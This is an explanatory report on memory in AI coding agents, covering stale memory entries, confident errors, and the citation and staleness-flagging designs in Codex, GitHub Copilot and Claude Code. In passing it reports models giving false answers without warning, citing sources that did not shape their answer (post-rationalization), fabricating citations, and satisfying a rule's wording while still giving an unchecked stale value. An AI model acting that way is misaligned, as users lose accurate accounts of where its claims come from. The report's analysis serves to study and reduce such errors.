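# Requiring AI agents to cite their memories and flag facts that may be out of date

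## How stored memories lead to confident errors

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks, not only to reply to messages. The model reads a context window, which is a stretch of text of limited length, and continues it. Zhang, Song and colleagues explain in *Memorix* (2026) that the model can write a request for a tool, such as a shell command or a file read. The surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the context window, and the model continues from the longer text. The context window is lost when the session ends, so an agent starting a new session has no record of its earlier work unless some other mechanism carries it over.

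People call that mechanism memory, but they use the word loosely. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for agent software, counts saved conversations, instruction files, searchable document collections and checkpoints of unfinished jobs as memory. The errors discussed here come from a narrower category, memory entries, which are notes that an agent or its software saved in an earlier session and can retrieve later. A recalled claim is a statement in an answer that rests on a memory entry rather than on something the agent has observed in the present session.

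Agents benefit from keeping notes. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant without memory that relearns the layout of the same codebase every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. But notes can go out of date because they stay the same while the project changes.

### From a note to an answer

A coding agent might read a project's configuration file on 3 March and save a note that the staging database (a copy for testing changes before release) uses port 5433, the number a program needs to connect to it. Writing the note is the first step of the memory cycle. Usually the agent or a separate model call picks out what seems worth keeping and condenses it. Du stresses that a well-designed system also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries.

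On 12 April a colleague moves the database to port 5440 and edits the configuration file. The agent is not running that day, and the note stays as it was.

On 2 May a user asks the agent which port the staging database uses. This starts the second step, retrieval, which can happen in several ways. According to Zhang and colleagues, the software inserts some files in full before the agent starts, the agent opens others with a tool when it judges them relevant, and a similarity search pulls fragments from a larger store. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), which used 1,540 questions about long conversations, accuracy varied by 20 points between retrieval methods and by only 3 to 8 points between ways of writing the entries. But those questions mostly test whether a method can find what someone said earlier, so a method can do well on them and still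 return facts that have since changed.

In the third step the software places the entry in the context window, next to the user's question, and the model answers from the combined text. Du writes the whole arrangement as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action (here, its answer), $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x_t$ is the new input, $M_t$ is the store of entries, $R$ is retrieval and $g_t$ is the agent's current goals. The formula has no term for the database itself. The move to port 5440 can affect the answer only through $x_t$, which covers user messages and tool results, or through an updated entry in $M_t$. Nobody updated the entry, so the agent will learn of the new port only if the user mentions it or the agent opens the configuration file. A look of this kind at the current source, whether a file, a tool, a record or a person, is a check.

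### Stored knowledge and trained knowledge

A model can also answer from what it learned in training. For example, it can state that PostgreSQL, a common database program, uses port 5432 by default without any memory entry, because that number appears throughout its training text. Trained knowledge can also go out of date. If a default changes after training ends, the model's weights, the numbers set during training, still reflect the old value.

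*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) separates memory in a model's weights from memory in outside files and databases, and notes that they differ in how far people can audit, edit and correct them. Du illustrates the difference by asking where exactly in the weights a user's birthday is. An engineer can open the note of 3 March, read its date and correct it. The weights have no comparable entry for PostgreSQL's default port, so a rule about citing memories cannot cover it. If the agent answers "5432", the user cannot tell from the wording whether the number came from a bad note or from the default in the weights.

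### What makes an error confident

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, where the model gives no specific answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%, so a score that counts only right answers would rank it below o4-mini even though it made far fewer errors.

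None of these three categories covers a false answer that comes with a warning. The warning matters when an answer comes from memory, because a user who reads "5433, but this may be old" has more reason to check the number than one who reads only "5433". A confident error is therefore a false statement that the agent makes without indicating that it might be false.

More accurate memory systems still make confident errors, and these may be harder to notice. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compares memory systems over long periods of use. When the most accurate system erred, it gave a specific wrong answer instead of abstaining 93.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate system. The most accurate system still made the fewest such errors overall, but a user who has learned to trust it will get little warning when it is wrong.

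### Why memory invites confident errors

Part of the reason is that saved notes sound certain, since shortening a remark tends to remove phrases like "I think" and "as of last week". *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations and store them. In one set of sessions, a user mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. Alice later lost that status and should have had only viewer access. When the conversation itself included the change, both products updated the entry, and an agent that relied on it granted none of the requests it should have refused. When the change happened in a session the agent never saw, both products kept a flat statement that Alice had become an administrator. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. The user's remark was true when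 it was made, and no attacker was involved. The test is small (sixteen requests per condition, all constructed, with one model deciding), so I would not read much into the exact percentages.

Agents often lose a claim's context when they write it to memory, though not always. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. They gave each combination claims from a source with no standing to settle the matter, such as a third party's report about the user. Of the 49 combinations, 48 stored at least some of these claims as though they had better backing. This happened to 17.8% of all the claims on average, but the systems kept only 26%, so roughly two thirds of the stored claims had lost their qualification.

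These errors also happen because a note removes the agent's reason to check. Without the note of 3 March, the agent would have had to open the configuration file on 2 May, and it would have found 5440. Du describes a case that is harder to correct, in which an agent wrongly concludes that a certain call to an outside service always fails, saves that lesson and avoids the call from then on. It therefore never collects the evidence that would overturn the lesson.

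*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) offers some experimental support. Models first worked through problems such as adding up a shopping list, with a planted mistake that led to a wrong total. A new session then began with either a blank note or a note that kept the wrong total but dropped the list, and the prompt pointed out which part of the sum was wrong. With the blank note, the two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3, declined to answer all 96 times. With the wrong total in the note, they gave wrong answers 17% and 57% of the time. Of the eight models tested, the four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined with either note. But when Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, all six models in that test returned the inherited wrong total in 49% to 100% of cases, including the ones that had declined before. This matters for the port because an agent that connects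 to a database has to supply some number.

The experiment has limits as evidence about agents. A model with a blank note has nothing to compute from, so it can do little except decline, as Kwon acknowledges. Kwon also counts a wrong value on the answer line as confident even when the surrounding prose contains a caveat, which is broader than the definition above. The models also had no file to open, so the experiment shows that a leftover value can replace an admission of ignorance, but it did not test whether the value also replaces a lookup, though that is plausible. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) study reliance on stale evidence directly, across models of different sizes, in *The Memory Trust Gap*.

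Users are badly placed to catch these errors. *Learning When to Remember* (2026), on coding agents, points out that a wrong memory, unlike a wrong answer, is hidden in the prompt, where it biases every later step of reasoning. The user on 2 May sees a port number but not the note.

### The two rules

The citation rule requires an agent to point to the memory entry a recalled claim is based on. The flagging rule requires the agent to say when a recalled claim is unchecked and may be out of date.

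A memory citation is a pointer that lets someone trace a claim back to its stored entry, and a staleness flag is a notice that changes how strongly the agent asserts the claim. Some coding agents already use parts of this scheme. For example, GitHub Copilot stores facts with references to code (GitHub, 2026). No known experiment tests the two rules together, so the evidence for them mostly concerns their parts.

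On 2 May the agent could answer the question about the port in four ways.

| Answer | What the agent writes | What the user learns about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | "The staging database uses port 5433." | Nothing about its origin or age |
| Cited | "The staging database uses port 5433. Source: memory entry of 3 March." | Which entry to open, and its date |
| Flagged | "My notes give port 5433 for the staging database. I have not checked this today, and it may be out of date." | That the number may be wrong |
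| Checked | "The staging database uses port 5440. I have just read this in the configuration file." | The current value and where to find it |

The bare answer is a confident error. The cited answer is too, but this is easy to miss because the citation is accurate. The entry exists and contains the number 5433, which was correct when the agent saved it. A user who checks the entry will confirm that the agent did not invent the port, but will still have the wrong port. The date helps only someone who already suspects that ports change.

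The flagged answer contains the same false number, but it is not a confident error because it warns the user. But the agent would have given the same warning on 2 April, when 5433 was still right, because nothing in its notes distinguishes the two days. Only the checked answer is true, and the agent can give it only if it has access to the file and takes the time to read it. Neither rule requires this check, so an agent can obey both by giving the old number with a pointer and a warning.

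An outdated port number is also easier to catch than Alice's outdated administrator status, which produced no error message. Someone who tries 5433 will often get a connection error within seconds and look for the right number.

### Five ways a recalled claim can fail

A wrong answer does not reveal which step of the cycle went wrong. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, make this complaint about tests that score only the final answer, since the fault may lie in the writing of an entry, in a missed update or in the answer itself. For the two rules, five failures need separate treatment:

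1. No such entry exists: the agent attributes port 5433 to a note that nobody saved.
2. The entry does not contain the claim: the note gives the port of the staging database, and the agent offers it as the port of the live one.
3. The entry was wrong when written: the agent misread the configuration file on 3 March.
4. The entry is stale, meaning true when recorded and false now: the port was 5433 until 12 April.
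5. The agent used the entry but did not cite it: the user gets 5433 with no way to trace it, whether or not the number is right.

Comparing the answer with the store can show that an entry is missing or does not contain the claim. If the entry was wrong from the start or has gone stale, the comparison finds no error, because the answer matches the entry and both disagree with the configuration file. AAIF similarly points out that a system can retrieve exactly what someone stored and still act on outdated information.

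## The rules in Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code

Comparing an answer with the memory store cannot show that a memory is out of date, so information about the project's current state has to come from somewhere else. OpenAI requires Codex to cite the memory files it used for an answer. GitHub has Copilot reread the code a memory is based on before using the memory, and Anthropic adds an age warning to older memory files in Claude Code.

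These designs depend mostly on the prompt, here meaning the standing instructions that the software places in the context window before the user's request. A model usually follows these instructions but can overlook or misread them, so a rule in a prompt is less reliable than one that ordinary code enforces.

### Codex: the memory prompt in February 2026

Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on the user's own computer, has public source code, so anyone can see how its memory prompt changed from one commit to the next (a commit is a recorded change to the code, with a short message from the developer). Codex keeps its memory in a folder of text files. The software puts a short summary into the prompt, and the agent can search a longer file, MEMORY.md, by keyword. MEMORY.md points to recaps of individual past sessions, with snippets of evidence from them.

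Before the changes of that month, the prompt already instructed the model to treat memory as "guidance, not truth". If a memory conflicted with the current files or tool results, the agent had to use the current state and correct the memory. This rule is sensible, but it only helps once the agent has seen a conflict. On 2 May, Codex could find 5433 in MEMORY.md, never open the configuration file, and still comply with the rule.

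On 13 February, *Update read_path prompt* (zuxin-oai, 2026) rewrote the instructions and added the citation rule. If the agent uses any relevant memory file, its reply must end with a single line that begins "Memory used" and lists the files and line ranges. The agent must omit this line from messages in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review) and whenever the user asks for no citations.

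The citation line covers the whole reply rather than individual claims. If an answer combines a port number from memory with a file path the agent just read, the list at the bottom doesn't show which sentences its items support. Pull requests are also exempt, so if Codex writes port 5433 into a deployment script, the user who set the task sees a citation, but the colleague who reviews the change does not.

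In the same commit, zuxin-oai told the agent to search the relevant memory files before opening the repository, especially when the user asks about a specific module. This probably saves time, but it also makes the agent more likely to answer from memory alone, which is when a stale value does harm.

On 24 February, zuxin-oai and jif-oai (2026), in *memories*, changed the citation into a structured block with a fixed format because the earlier prompt had allowed inconsistent lookups and citations. They also restricted the agent to ignoring memory only for clearly self-contained requests, and gave it a small search budget for each lookup. Both this commit message and the one of 13 February list testing as "not run" because the changes touched only prompt text. Ordinary software tests would have shown little about a prompt, but neither commit includes evidence of how often the model follows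 the instructions.

The change that deals most directly with staleness is *Tune memory read-path for stale facts* (Liu, 2026), made on 28 February. It added a rule that weighs the risk that a fact has drifted against the effort of verifying it. The agent should consider checking facts that are easy to look up locally. In other cases it may answer from older memory with "visible provenance", which presumably means making clear where the claim came from. The staging port is easy to check because the configuration file is on the same machine and the agent can read it with one tool call. A limit that a supplier once agreed to by telephone would be much harder to check.

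Showing that a claim came from memory is close to flagging it as stale, but it doesn't tell the reader that the claim may be out of date. Liu also made clear that an agent that discovers a stale detail should correct MEMORY.md as well as its answer in the same turn, since otherwise the next session starts from the old value. The commit message attributes the change to "some staleness eval work" but gives no results, and OpenAI does not appear to have published that work. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell whether the rule reduces reliance on stale entries, or by how much.

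### Later changes to the Codex prompt

*Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese-language walk-through of the source code, quotes a later version of the prompt. The model should skip memory only for requests such as a simple translation or a one-line shell command, and should take a quick look at memory when unsure. It must consider the risk of drift when deciding whether to verify a memory. If it used relevant memory files, it must end the reply with exactly one citation block.

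In this version, however, the agent may no longer update memories unless the user explicitly asks, and even then it may only leave a small note for a background process to merge. If Codex opens the configuration file on 2 May and finds 5440, it can answer correctly, but it must leave the old entry in place unless the user tells it to change it. This gives up some of what Liu's same-turn update was meant to achieve. One possible benefit is that an agent that has misunderstood something can't immediately overwrite a good entry.

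The old entry may still change later. Once a session has been idle for six hours (the default), a background model can extract new memories from its transcript, and a second agent merges them into MEMORY.md. A session in which Codex read port 5440 could lead to a correction if the first model extracts the port as a memory and the second agent detects that it contradicts the old entry.

OpenAI also tries to keep some short-lived facts out of the memory store. According to *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, Codex instructs the model that extracts memories to save nothing from a session that yielded mostly temporary facts, such as live metrics, which a later agent should look up again. A port number might well be saved anyway, because it can stay the same for months.

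OpenAI's user documentation, *Memories*, describes Codex's memory feature as a "helpful local recall layer" that is off by default, and advises teams to keep binding rules in checked-in files. It does not mention citations or warnings about stale facts.

### Citation counts as a reason to keep a memory

The structured block has a second use, because a program reads it too. OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the developer notes that accompany the code, and the Chinese walk-through together describe what happens after a reply:

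1. The program parses the citation and finds the identifiers of the earlier sessions that the cited memories came from.
2. For each of those sessions it adds one to a usage count and sets the date of last use to the present.
3. When the background merge next runs, it ignores sessions whose memories have gone unused for longer than a set limit, 30 days by default. For memories that no reply has ever cited, the clock starts when the model generated them.
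4. It ranks the remaining sessions by usage count, then by date, and takes at most a fixed number of them, by default 256.
5. The merging agent removes from MEMORY.md whatever only the dropped sessions supported.

Each citation therefore makes the memory more likely to be kept. This is a reasonable way to measure usefulness, since an entry that agents keep using is probably worth its space. But the count rises by one whether the cited fact was true or false.

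An often-cited stale entry could therefore last longer than one that is never cited. Suppose Codex generated the note about port 5433 on 3 March and no reply ever cited it. The note would drop out of the selection after 2 April, so on 2 May the agent would have to read the configuration file. Now suppose a reply cited the note on 25 March, while the port was still correct, which keeps the note eligible until 24 April. On 20 April, eight days after the move, a user asks about the port, and Codex answers "5433" with a correct citation. That citation extends the note's eligibility to 20 May, even though the citation rule should help people catch the error.

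This problem is worse because Codex keeps one record per past session, so a citation of one fact counts for everything from that session. If the session of 3 March also produced a useful build command, each citation of that command keeps the port number in memory longer, even if nobody has asked about the port for months.

A memory may still count as used when the agent takes it as a lead, checks it and finds it wrong. The agent has to cite any relevant memory files it used, and the quoted rule makes no exception for this case. But frequent use also gives users and agents more opportunities to notice a mistake, and the merging agent can replace an old value when a newer session contradicts it. No published measurement shows whether frequent use does more to preserve wrong memories or to correct them. Where agents seldom check, though, it seems more likely to preserve them.

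### GitHub Copilot: checking the code behind a memory

GitHub Copilot's memory uses a different kind of citation, called an evidence citation, which links a memory entry to the material it was based on, in this case specific lines of code.

In an example from GitHub, Copilot reviews a pull request and finds that a developer has changed the same version number in the client code, the server code and the documentation. It calls a storage tool to save the fact that the three must match. The entry lists the three files with their line numbers and gives the reason, which is that the integration can fail if the versions differ. The next agent to change one of the numbers sees the entry and changes the others too.

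When a session starts, the software inserts the most recent entries for that repository into the prompt. In the prompt, GitHub instructs the agent to open the cited lines before applying an entry. If the code contradicts the entry or the cited lines don't exist, GitHub encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lines support the entry and it proves useful, the agent should store it again, which refreshes its date.

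This design handles the staging port well. The entry of 3 March would cite the line of the configuration file that gave 5433. On 2 May the agent would open that line, find 5440, save the new number and answer with it. The check works because the cited file changes when the project changes. In Codex, the recaps behind an entry describe past sessions, so the evidence from 3 March would still show 5433, and an agent that checked only the recaps would confirm the old number.

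GitHub considered using a background service instead to merge duplicate facts and remove expired ones. It judged this too complex and too expensive at its scale, and GitHub would still have needed a way to reconcile entries with the code when an agent read them. Developers work on several branches (parallel versions of the code) at once, so a logging convention may hold on one branch but not on another. An agent that checks an entry just before using it can check it against the relevant branch. This takes a few file reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's testing.

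The check can confirm only what the cited lines show. In the version-number example, they show that the three numbers are equal today, but not that the integration would fail if they differed, or that no fourth file now needs the same change. An agent could find every cited line as expected and still apply a rule that has become incomplete. Similarly, a configuration file may still contain 5433 while a setting elsewhere overrides it.

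Some memories have no code to check them against. GitHub's documentation separates facts about a repository from a user's personal preferences, whose citations may include the user's own words. Copilot uses its "best judgment" to decide whether a preference still applies. A quotation can show that the user once asked for short commit messages, but only the user knows whether they still want them.

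GitHub also promises in its documentation that Copilot uses only validated facts. In the engineering post, it describes a prompt that tells the agent to validate them. This is a weaker guarantee unless another part of the software blocks entries the agent has not checked, and GitHub does not describe such a block.

### What GitHub's tests measured

GitHub tested the design by planting false memories in repositories. These memories contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that across all test cases the agents consistently checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories.

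This is encouraging evidence that agents do open the cited lines, but GitHub does not report how many cases it tested or how often the agents failed. The planted entries were also fairly easy to reject, because an agent that checks the citation can see that the line is missing. GitHub does not describe a harder test, in which the cited line still looks right but the fact has changed elsewhere.

In another test, closer to ordinary use, GitHub let agents fill the store by working through older tasks, and deliberately included too many memories from abandoned branches. With this store, Copilot's code review improved by 3% in precision (the share of its comments that were right) and 4% in recall (the share of real problems that it found). The memories therefore helped on balance, although GitHub does not report how many were false or how often a false one influenced a review.

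The largest figures come from an A/B test, in which some developers' agents had memory and others' did not:

| Copilot agent | Measure | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Pull requests merged | 90% | 83% |
| Code review | Positive feedback on comments | 77% | 75% |

GitHub puts the probability of differences this large arising by chance below 0.00001. The share of the coding agent's pull requests that developers did not merge fell from 17% to 10%.

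But the A/B test compares memory with no memory, so it cannot isolate the effect of the citations. An agent that knows a repository's build commands and conventions should do better work whether or not it rechecks them. Measuring the citations' effect would require a third group of agents with the same memories but without the citations or the instruction to check them. The outcome also measures confident errors only indirectly, because a developer may merge a pull request that contains one. The 7-point gain is good evidence that Copilot's memory as a whole is useful, but it provides little evidence about the citation rule.

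### Expiry after a fixed time

GitHub also deletes old memories. When it opened the feature to paying users, it announced that memories would expire automatically after 28 days, to keep out stale information. According to the later documentation, GitHub deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry. The difference is smaller than it seems, because the engineering post had already described agents storing good entries again to refresh their dates.

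A fixed limit needs no judgement from the model, and it caps how long an unused stale entry can survive. But it isn't tied to when facts change. Under a 28-day limit, an unused note of 3 March would be deleted on 31 March, when port 5433 was still correct. A note saved on 10 April would become wrong two days later but remain until 8 May, so the agent would still have it when the user asked their question on 2 May. An agent can recover a deleted port number by reading one file, but a lesson that took hours of debugging is much harder to recover, which is a good reason to extend an entry's life when it is used.

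Copilot and Codex differ in what kind of use keeps a memory from expiring. Copilot restarts the timer after a successful validation, so a stale fact about the code should expire, provided the agent really performs the check. In Codex, a citation is enough. Copilot's user preferences fall somewhere in between, because the model validates them by its own judgement.

### Claude Code: a notice about age

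In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software attaches an age notice to older memory files. According to *memory aging*, a third-party guide that quotes the product's source code, a function calculates a memory file's age in days from the time it was last modified. Only if the file is more than one day old does the function add a short text, which gives the age and describes memories as "point-in-time observations, not live state". The text includes a warning that claims about how code behaves, and citations of a file and line, may be outdated, and ends with the instruction "Verify against current code before asserting as fact."

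The age appears as a phrase such as "47 days ago" because, according to a comment in the code, models are poor at date arithmetic and are less likely to consider whether a memory is out of date when they see a raw timestamp. A later section covers whether such labels make models more careful.

Another third-party guide, *staleness management*, quotes the same notice but describes the one-day threshold as configurable. The threshold is fixed in the code in *memory aging*, so the two guides may describe different versions. *staleness management* also advises trusting stable claims, such as a team's choice of a major tool, more than volatile ones, such as the number of data models in a codebase. The age notice does not make this distinction.

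On 2 May the notice would list the port entry as 60 days old. On 11 April, when 5433 was still correct, the notice would have been the same except that the age would have been 39 days. This is a crude way to trigger a check, but it takes little computation and errs on the side of caution, since nearly every memory more than a day old will carry the notice. The risk is that a warning on almost every memory gives the model little help in deciding which to check first.

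The notice can also be missing when the agent needs it, because the function measures the age of the file rather than the age of each fact in it. If Claude Code adds an unrelated line to the file on 1 May, the file counts as one day old on 2 May and the notice disappears, although the port number still dates from March.

The caution in Anthropic's notice about file-and-line citations also applies to Copilot's design. If a colleague inserts ten lines at the top of a file, a citation to line 12 now points to different code, even though the remembered fact hasn't changed. GitHub has the agent repair the citation, while Anthropic lets the agent decide how far to trust it.

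An agent can comply with the notice "Verify against current code before asserting as fact" by opening the configuration file and answering "5440", or by telling the user that "5433" comes from old notes instead of stating it as fact. The notice does not require the agent to name the memory file or pass the warning on, so if the agent disregards it and just answers "5433", the user will not learn that the software had attached a warning.

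Of the three, only Codex requires the agent to cite memories in its answer. None of the quoted instructions requires the agent to tell the user that an unchecked claim may be out of date, although Codex helps somewhat by showing the user where information came from.

| | Codex | GitHub Copilot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the citation points to | Lines in the memory files behind the answer | Lines of code behind the memory entry, or sometimes the user's own words for a preference | The age notice requires none, though memory files may contain references to code |
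| Who reads the citation | The user, and a program that counts use | The agent, before it applies the entry | The agent, with a caution that the reference may be outdated |
| What triggers a check | The model's estimate of drift against effort | The agent's intention to use an entry | A memory file more than one day old |
| What the user sees | A citation at the end of the reply | An answer with no required citation or flag; repository owners can review and delete stored facts | An answer with no required citation or flag, because the notice addresses the agent |

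## What a citation to a memory shows

Suppose that on 2 May Codex answers "The staging database uses port 5433" and cites the memory entry from 3 March. The user could learn up to three things from this citation: that the entry exists, that it supports the claim by stating the same fact, and that the agent drew the answer from it. This last property is called faithfulness. A citation lacks it when the agent writes the answer from another source and adds a matching citation afterwards.

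A program can look up the identifier to see whether the cited entry exists, and a reader can compare the entry with the claim to judge whether it supports it. To test faithfulness, meaning whether the answer depended on the entry, someone has to remove or alter the entry, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes.

A stale answer can pass all three tests, but the tests can still show that an agent invented an entry, misread one or cited the wrong one.

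### Looking up the entry

A citation to an entry that nobody saved is the easiest failure to catch, because ordinary code can search the memory store for the entry. In its developer guide on citation formats, OpenAI recommends giving every citable unit an identifier that stays the same between runs and telling the model never to invent one. A program then extracts the citations from the answer and matches them to their sources.

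Stable identifiers matter more for memory than for published documents, since agents keep rewriting their notes. Codex cites line ranges in MEMORY.md, and the background merge can move those lines. Someone who audits an old answer by opening line 40 may find an unrelated fact there, unless they have the version of the file from when the answer was written.

Citations to outside works are much harder to check than citations to memories. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked up 40,840 citations that models had produced from training alone, using five databases of papers and court decisions. The lookup classed 22% as real, 43% as fabricated and 35% as unverifiable. These results matched human labels for only 46% of a sample, partly because a work missing from a database may still exist. If an identifier is missing from a memory store, however, the agent either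 invented it or cited an entry that someone has since deleted.

Software can also prevent the failure in advance. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe a memory system with a "citation lock". If $O$ is the set of entries the agent opened while answering and $C$ is the set it cites, the lock requires

$$C \subseteq O$$

and also requires that some entry in $C$ support every claim in the answer. An agent that cannot meet both conditions has to abstain. The agent's interface offers no way to cite an unopened entry, so Zhu and Wu conclude that fabrication is "structurally excluded".

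That conclusion holds for invented citations but is too strong for invented claims. The interface can enforce $C \subseteq O$ mechanically, but checking that a cited note supports a claim depends on how well a model reads the text. An agent could open the note about the staging database, cite it for the live database's port, and still satisfy $C \subseteq O$.

### Comparing the claim with the entry

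Researchers usually measure support by splitting an answer into separate claims and comparing each with the text it cites. SourceCheckup, the framework in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), divides medical answers into individual facts. The judge can be a person, a language model, or a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

Citation precision and citation recall summarise the results. Precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and recall is the share of claims recalled from memory that have a supporting citation. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) credits this way of scoring to Gao and colleagues, whose ALCE benchmark appeared in 2023.

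Suppose an agent's answer contains four recalled claims and three citations:

| Recalled claim | Cited entry | Does the entry support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The staging database uses port 5433 | "Staging database: port 5433" | Yes |
| The live database uses port 5433 | "Staging database: port 5433" | No |
| The full test run takes 20 minutes | "Full test run: 20 minutes" | Yes |
| Deployments happen on Tuesdays | None | No citation to compare |

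Two of the three citations support their claims, and two of the four claims have a supporting citation:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{2}{4}$$

Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 4/7, or about 0.57.

The agent could raise its precision to 2/2 by dropping the citation for the live database and keeping the false claim. Its recall would stay at 2/4. An agent can therefore improve its precision by citing only where it is safe, so precision and recall should be reported together. Neither measures staleness, since the claim about the staging port counts as a success in both.

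Codex gives one citation block for the whole reply, so a checker would have to guess which claim each citation belongs to before calculating either number.

### How often citations support their claims

Recent measurements come from question answering over documents, with no agent memory involved. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, report results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark in which a model answers questions about long texts and cites individual sentences. GPT-4o judges the citations, and the scores below are averages over five datasets:

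| Model | How it learned to cite | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructions and one example in the prompt | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | Instructions and one example in the prompt | 65.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Instructions and one example in the prompt | 67.2 |
| LongCite-8B | Training on answers with citations | 72.0 |
| LongCite-8B with SelfCite | Further training, then choosing the best of several citations | 79.1 |

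An 8-billion-parameter model with the right training beat much larger models that were only prompted. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. Scores also depend heavily on the task. GPT-4o's recall was 79% on questions about a single document but 56% on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several. In *MCiteBench* (2025), which also includes figures and tables, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 84% on explanation questions with a single correct source.

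Models are generally better at naming the right document than at finding the right passage in it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite a document and quote a passage from it after every claim. On biomedical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for documents and 6 for passages. Some of the passage errors were inexact quotations, and the score rose to 24 when a program matched these to the closest text in the document. The order of the documents also mattered, as 82% of the citations on these questions went to the first two of five documents.

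Citing the right passage should be easier with memory, where an entry is often a single line. But Codex citations use line ranges in a long file, which OpenAI's guide describes as harder for the model than citing whole blocks. An agent could plausibly name MEMORY.md correctly but point to the wrong lines.

A test that only matches document names can misjudge whether a citation supports an answer. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) examined one model's short answers and found that 6.2% were wrong despite having a correct citation. Another 7% cited a document other than the expected one, but it still supported the answer.

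### Testing where the answer came from

Suppose another memory entry records that the analytics database uses port 5432. The agent answers "5432" and cites the entry. But 5432 is also PostgreSQL's default port, so the model may have produced the number from its training and then found the matching entry.

A model can cite a document that supports its statement but had no effect on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a faithful citation as one where the model received the cited document, and the document supports the statement and has a causal effect on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same problem in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on. Models also do the reverse, inventing a citation for a verdict that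 follows the real law.

Faithfulness, meaning whether the agent used the entry it cites, matters to anyone who maintains the notes. If the analytics database moves to a new port and a colleague corrects the cited entry, an agent that used the entry will give the new port, but an agent that answered from training may keep giving the old one, 5432, because the entry had no influence on its answer.

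Chuang and colleagues turn the removal test into numbers. Let $C$ now stand for everything in the context, $E$ for the cited text and $r$ for the statement. The first score measures how much less likely the model is to write $r$ once the cited text has gone:

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The second measures whether the cited text is enough by itself:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

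A large drop means the model needed the cited text, and a hold near or above zero means it needed little other context. Suppose the model gives "5433" a probability of 0.90 with the staging note and 0.01 without it. The drop in log probability is $\log 90$, about 4.5. The probability of "5432" might fall only from 0.95 to 0.80, a log-probability drop of about 0.17, because the model also learned that number in training.

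However, a small drop doesn't prove that a citation is unfaithful. Several of Codex's memory files may contain 5433, so if a tester removes one copy, the model can read another. Changing the entry is often more informative. If the tester changes the cited note to 5499 and the agent still answers "5433", the number must have come from somewhere else in that run, though the agent may have used the cited note in the first run.

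These tests also need access that users seldom have. The scores require the model's probabilities, and even a simple rerun requires control over the memory store. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) takes the stricter view that assessing faithfulness requires examining the model's internal computation, which users of a closed product cannot do.

### Experiments with planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested a related condition, which is that adding irrelevant text to the context should not move a citation. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer from documents. The experiment had four steps:

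1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, using five Wikipedia passages for each, and cited its statements.
2. The researchers took a short cited statement, typically two to four tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and appended it to a different document.
3. The model answered again with the doctored document in its context.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the doctored document for that statement.

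A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text isn't evidence for anything, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that made the same change to the context without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

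Both studies used Natural Questions, and these are the shares of cases in which the model cited the doctored text:

| Where the planted words went | Command R+ (Wallat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B (Khan and Bhuyan) |
|---|---|---|
| A document unrelated to the question | 12% | 11% |
| A relevant document that the first answer did not cite | 57% | 14% |
| A document that the first answer cited for something else | 55% | 13% (only 69 cases) |

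The results agree for unrelated documents and differ by a factor of about four for the others. Part of the gap comes from how reruns were counted. Wallat and colleagues left out the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. Counting those as cases without a planted citation would lower their 57% to around 38%, still far above 14%. The models, prompts and planted words also differed. Rates vary by subject too, and Khan and Bhuyan found only 2.9% on a set of questions about general web text.

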